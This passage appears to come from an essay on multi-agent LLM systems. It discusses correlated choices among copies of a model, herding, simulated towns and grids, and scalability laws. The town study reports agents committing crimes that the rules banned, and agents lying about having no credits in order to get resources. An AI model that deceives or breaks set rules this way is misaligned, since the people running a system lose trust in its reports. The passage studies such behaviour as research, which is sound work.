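Separate workspaces prevent agents from overwriting one another, but they do not make copies of a model behave differently. Eighteen of Anthropic's 30 agents chose the same branch name. They had started together, so messages are an unlikely explanation. In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in different runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". Over half of another swarm built either ray tracers or compilers when told to make something impressive. Those agents could communicate, so that case is less clear, but communicating did not prevent similar failures.

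Similarity between agents describes this behaviour, while headcount and interaction density do not. An experimenter can measure similarity by giving agents the same situation separately and counting how often two of them make the same choice. If 18 of 30 answers were identical, a randomly chosen pair would match at least 35% of the time.

In *Crowded at the Frontier*, Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026) tested the effect of similarity among agents while keeping headcount fixed. Eleven agents repeatedly chose between two sides, and those on the less crowded side won. They exchanged no messages and saw only their own record and which side had won recent rounds. Some ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro and the rest on the weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

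A good strategy can defeat itself in this game. Suppose each weaker agent picks side A 60% of the time, and each stronger agent anticipates this and picks B 80% of the time. If 10 of 100 agents are strong, about 44 agents choose B, which is the winning side. If 40 are strong, about 56 choose B, and most of the strong agents lose. Chong and colleagues calculate the share of strong agents at which their advantage disappears:

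f* = 2ε / (2ε + 2q − 1)

Here ε is how far the weaker agents' preference departs from an even split, and q is how reliably a strong agent picks the opposite side. In the example, ε is 0.1 and q is 0.8, so f* is 25%.

In the experiment, a single Pro agent had a small and uncertain advantage. Two or three had none, and six did worse than the Flash-Lite agents. Giving each agent a private random number did not restore the advantage, because the agents' choices rarely followed it. This was a pilot with one pair of models. The Pro agents may also have shared a habit rather than anticipated what the others would do. Either explanation involves similarity, since the total number of agents and the flow of information stayed the same throughout.

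Similarity also changes what a large headcount does. If each agent has an even chance of choosing an option, the share that chooses it varies from one occasion to the next with a standard deviation of

½ √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N)

where N is the headcount and ρ is the correlation between two agents' choices. For independent agents, ρ is zero, and the standard deviation falls from 9.1 percentage points with 30 agents to 1.6 with 1,000. If ρ is 0.36, it barely changes, from 30.9 points to 30.0. Adding more copies then does almost nothing to smooth out demand for a server.

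Contact between agents can add to this sameness. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) let models see what others had recommended. Their recommendations moved away from independent judgement about nine times as far as people's had in an earlier experiment on music downloads, although the two tasks were too different for an exact comparison. Hiding other agents' choices could reduce this herding, but copies that already make the same choice alone would still do so.

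Similarity among agents is useful when they need to agree and does harm mainly when they need to spread out, as they do across servers or projects. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) finds that signals of similarity can lead models to cooperate in games such as the prisoner's dilemma, where they typically defect.

### Simulated towns and grids

Simulated places give agents something like physical space. Akkil and colleagues put ten agents in each of five identical towns for 15 days. The towns had more than 40 locations, and what an agent could do depended on where it was. The rules banned theft, violence and arson. Agents died if they ran out of energy or if the others voted to remove them.

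| Model in the town | Alive after 15 days | Recorded crimes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | none |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | rose steadily throughout |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 (all dead within four days) | rose rapidly until the collapse |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | few |
| All four models | 3 | rose quickly, then levelled off |

The towns began with the same headcount, layout and rules, so these cannot account for the differences. The density of relationships does not explain them either. Agents could label their relationships with one another, and the Gemini agents labelled 48% of the possible links, compared with 36% for Claude and 1% for GPT-5-mini. The Gemini and Claude results fit the idea that more contact brings more conflict, but the GPT-5-mini agents labelled almost no relationships and all died. Labels are also a poor measure of contact, because they do not show how often two agents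 met.

Results from the mixed town suggest that an agent's behavior depends on which agents it lives with as well as on its model. Grok agents broke the rules in 4.6% of their actions when they lived only with one another, but in 0.4% when they lived with other models. Only three Grok agents lived in the mixed town, so one unusual agent could have changed the result considerably.

Akkil and colleagues ran each town several times and report that the broad outcomes were consistent, but their figures come from one representative run per town. The crime count also misses some misconduct, including 18 confirmed cases in the Claude town where an agent falsely claimed to have no credits when asking for some. Because every town started with ten agents, the study cannot show whether a town of a hundred would fare worse.

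*TerraLingua* began each run with 20 agents on a 50-by-50 grid and varied the agents' conditions, running each condition five times. Agents lived for at most 100 steps, and a run ended after 3,000 steps if the population had not died out.

| Condition | Food | Recent steps shown to each agent | Texts left by others | Average survival of the population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | scarce | 1 | readable | 1,671 steps |
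| Long memory | scarce | 20 | readable | 755 steps |
| Abundant food | plentiful | 20 | readable | 419 steps |
| Hidden texts | scarce | 1 | unreadable | 2,251 steps |

Populations survived less than half as long when agents saw more of their past, which fits an overload explanation. Populations whose agents could not read others' texts survived longest. However, survival times varied widely, so five runs per condition give only rough averages.

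The interaction networks are harder to interpret. With hidden texts, 5% of possible pairs of agents ever interacted, compared with 15% when food was abundant. The denser condition had more aggression per community, but the sparser one had more per agent (0.12 labelled cases compared with 0.093). Agents with abundant food also had a longer memory, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of food and memory.

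The density figures also have the problem that they cover a whole run, while most pairs of agents in a long run are never alive at the same time. If births came at an even rate and every agent lived for 100 steps, only about 9% of pairs would overlap in a run of 2,251 steps, compared with 42% in a run of 419. On that rough estimate, over half of the pairs that could have met did so when texts were hidden, but only about a third did when food was abundant. The hidden-text population, which looked sparser, may therefore have had denser contact. Counting interactions per agent per step would avoid this problem.

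### What the rodents add

The best reason to keep the analogy is that it directs attention to interference between agents, which an operator can measure and limit. Operators know how many agents they have launched, but they may not know how often those agents overwrite one another's work. *Improving the Efficiency of Language Agent Teams with Adaptive Task Graphs* (2026) notes that researchers rarely measure overwriting, simultaneous edits or message volume, although these show how often agents interfere with one another.

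The animal studies also show that such measurements are easy to misread, because animals can interact less when they have withdrawn and more when they are making peace. An operator who knew only that agents were sending half as many messages could mistake a group that had given up for one that had recovered.

The best argument for dropping the analogy is that engineers already have more precise theories. Mieczkowski and colleagues compare agent teams to distributed systems, in which many computers work at once, exchange messages and sometimes fail. If a fraction p of a task can run in parallel, Amdahl's law limits the speed-up from N agents to 1/((1 − p) + p/N). With p = 0.9, five agents can finish at most 3.6 times as fast as one. In their experiments, teams with assigned tasks had a median speed-up of 1.36. Self-organised teams had a median of 0.88, which means they were typically slower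 than a single agent.

Amdahl's law explains why extra agents stop helping, but not why they start to do harm. For that, Mieczkowski and colleagues suggest testing the Universal Scalability Law, which in its usual form gives the output of N workers, relative to one, as

N / (1 + α(N − 1) + βN(N − 1))

The α term represents waiting for shared resources, and the β term represents the work of keeping every pair consistent. If α is 0.02 and β is 0.001, output peaks with 31 agents, at about 12 times that of a single agent, and falls to about 8 times with 100. If each agent has to stay consistent with only four others, 4 replaces N − 1 in the last term. A hundred agents then produce about 30 times as much as one, and adding more never reduces the total. These values are invented, but the interaction-density hypothesis can be written as this formula without reference to mice.

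It also leaves out the associations that made Calhoun's work famous, such as moral decay and inevitable extinction, which have no clear bearing on a code repository. However, Mieczkowski and colleagues acknowledge that agents use ambiguous natural language and can fail in ways that ordinary computers do not. Their framework suits conflicting edits and delays, while contagion models are more useful for persuasion and the spread of cheating.

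Explaining the effects of similarity among agents requires yet another theory. Chong and colleagues cite work on "algorithmic monoculture" showing that when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, results for the group can get worse even if the algorithm makes each decision-maker more accurate.
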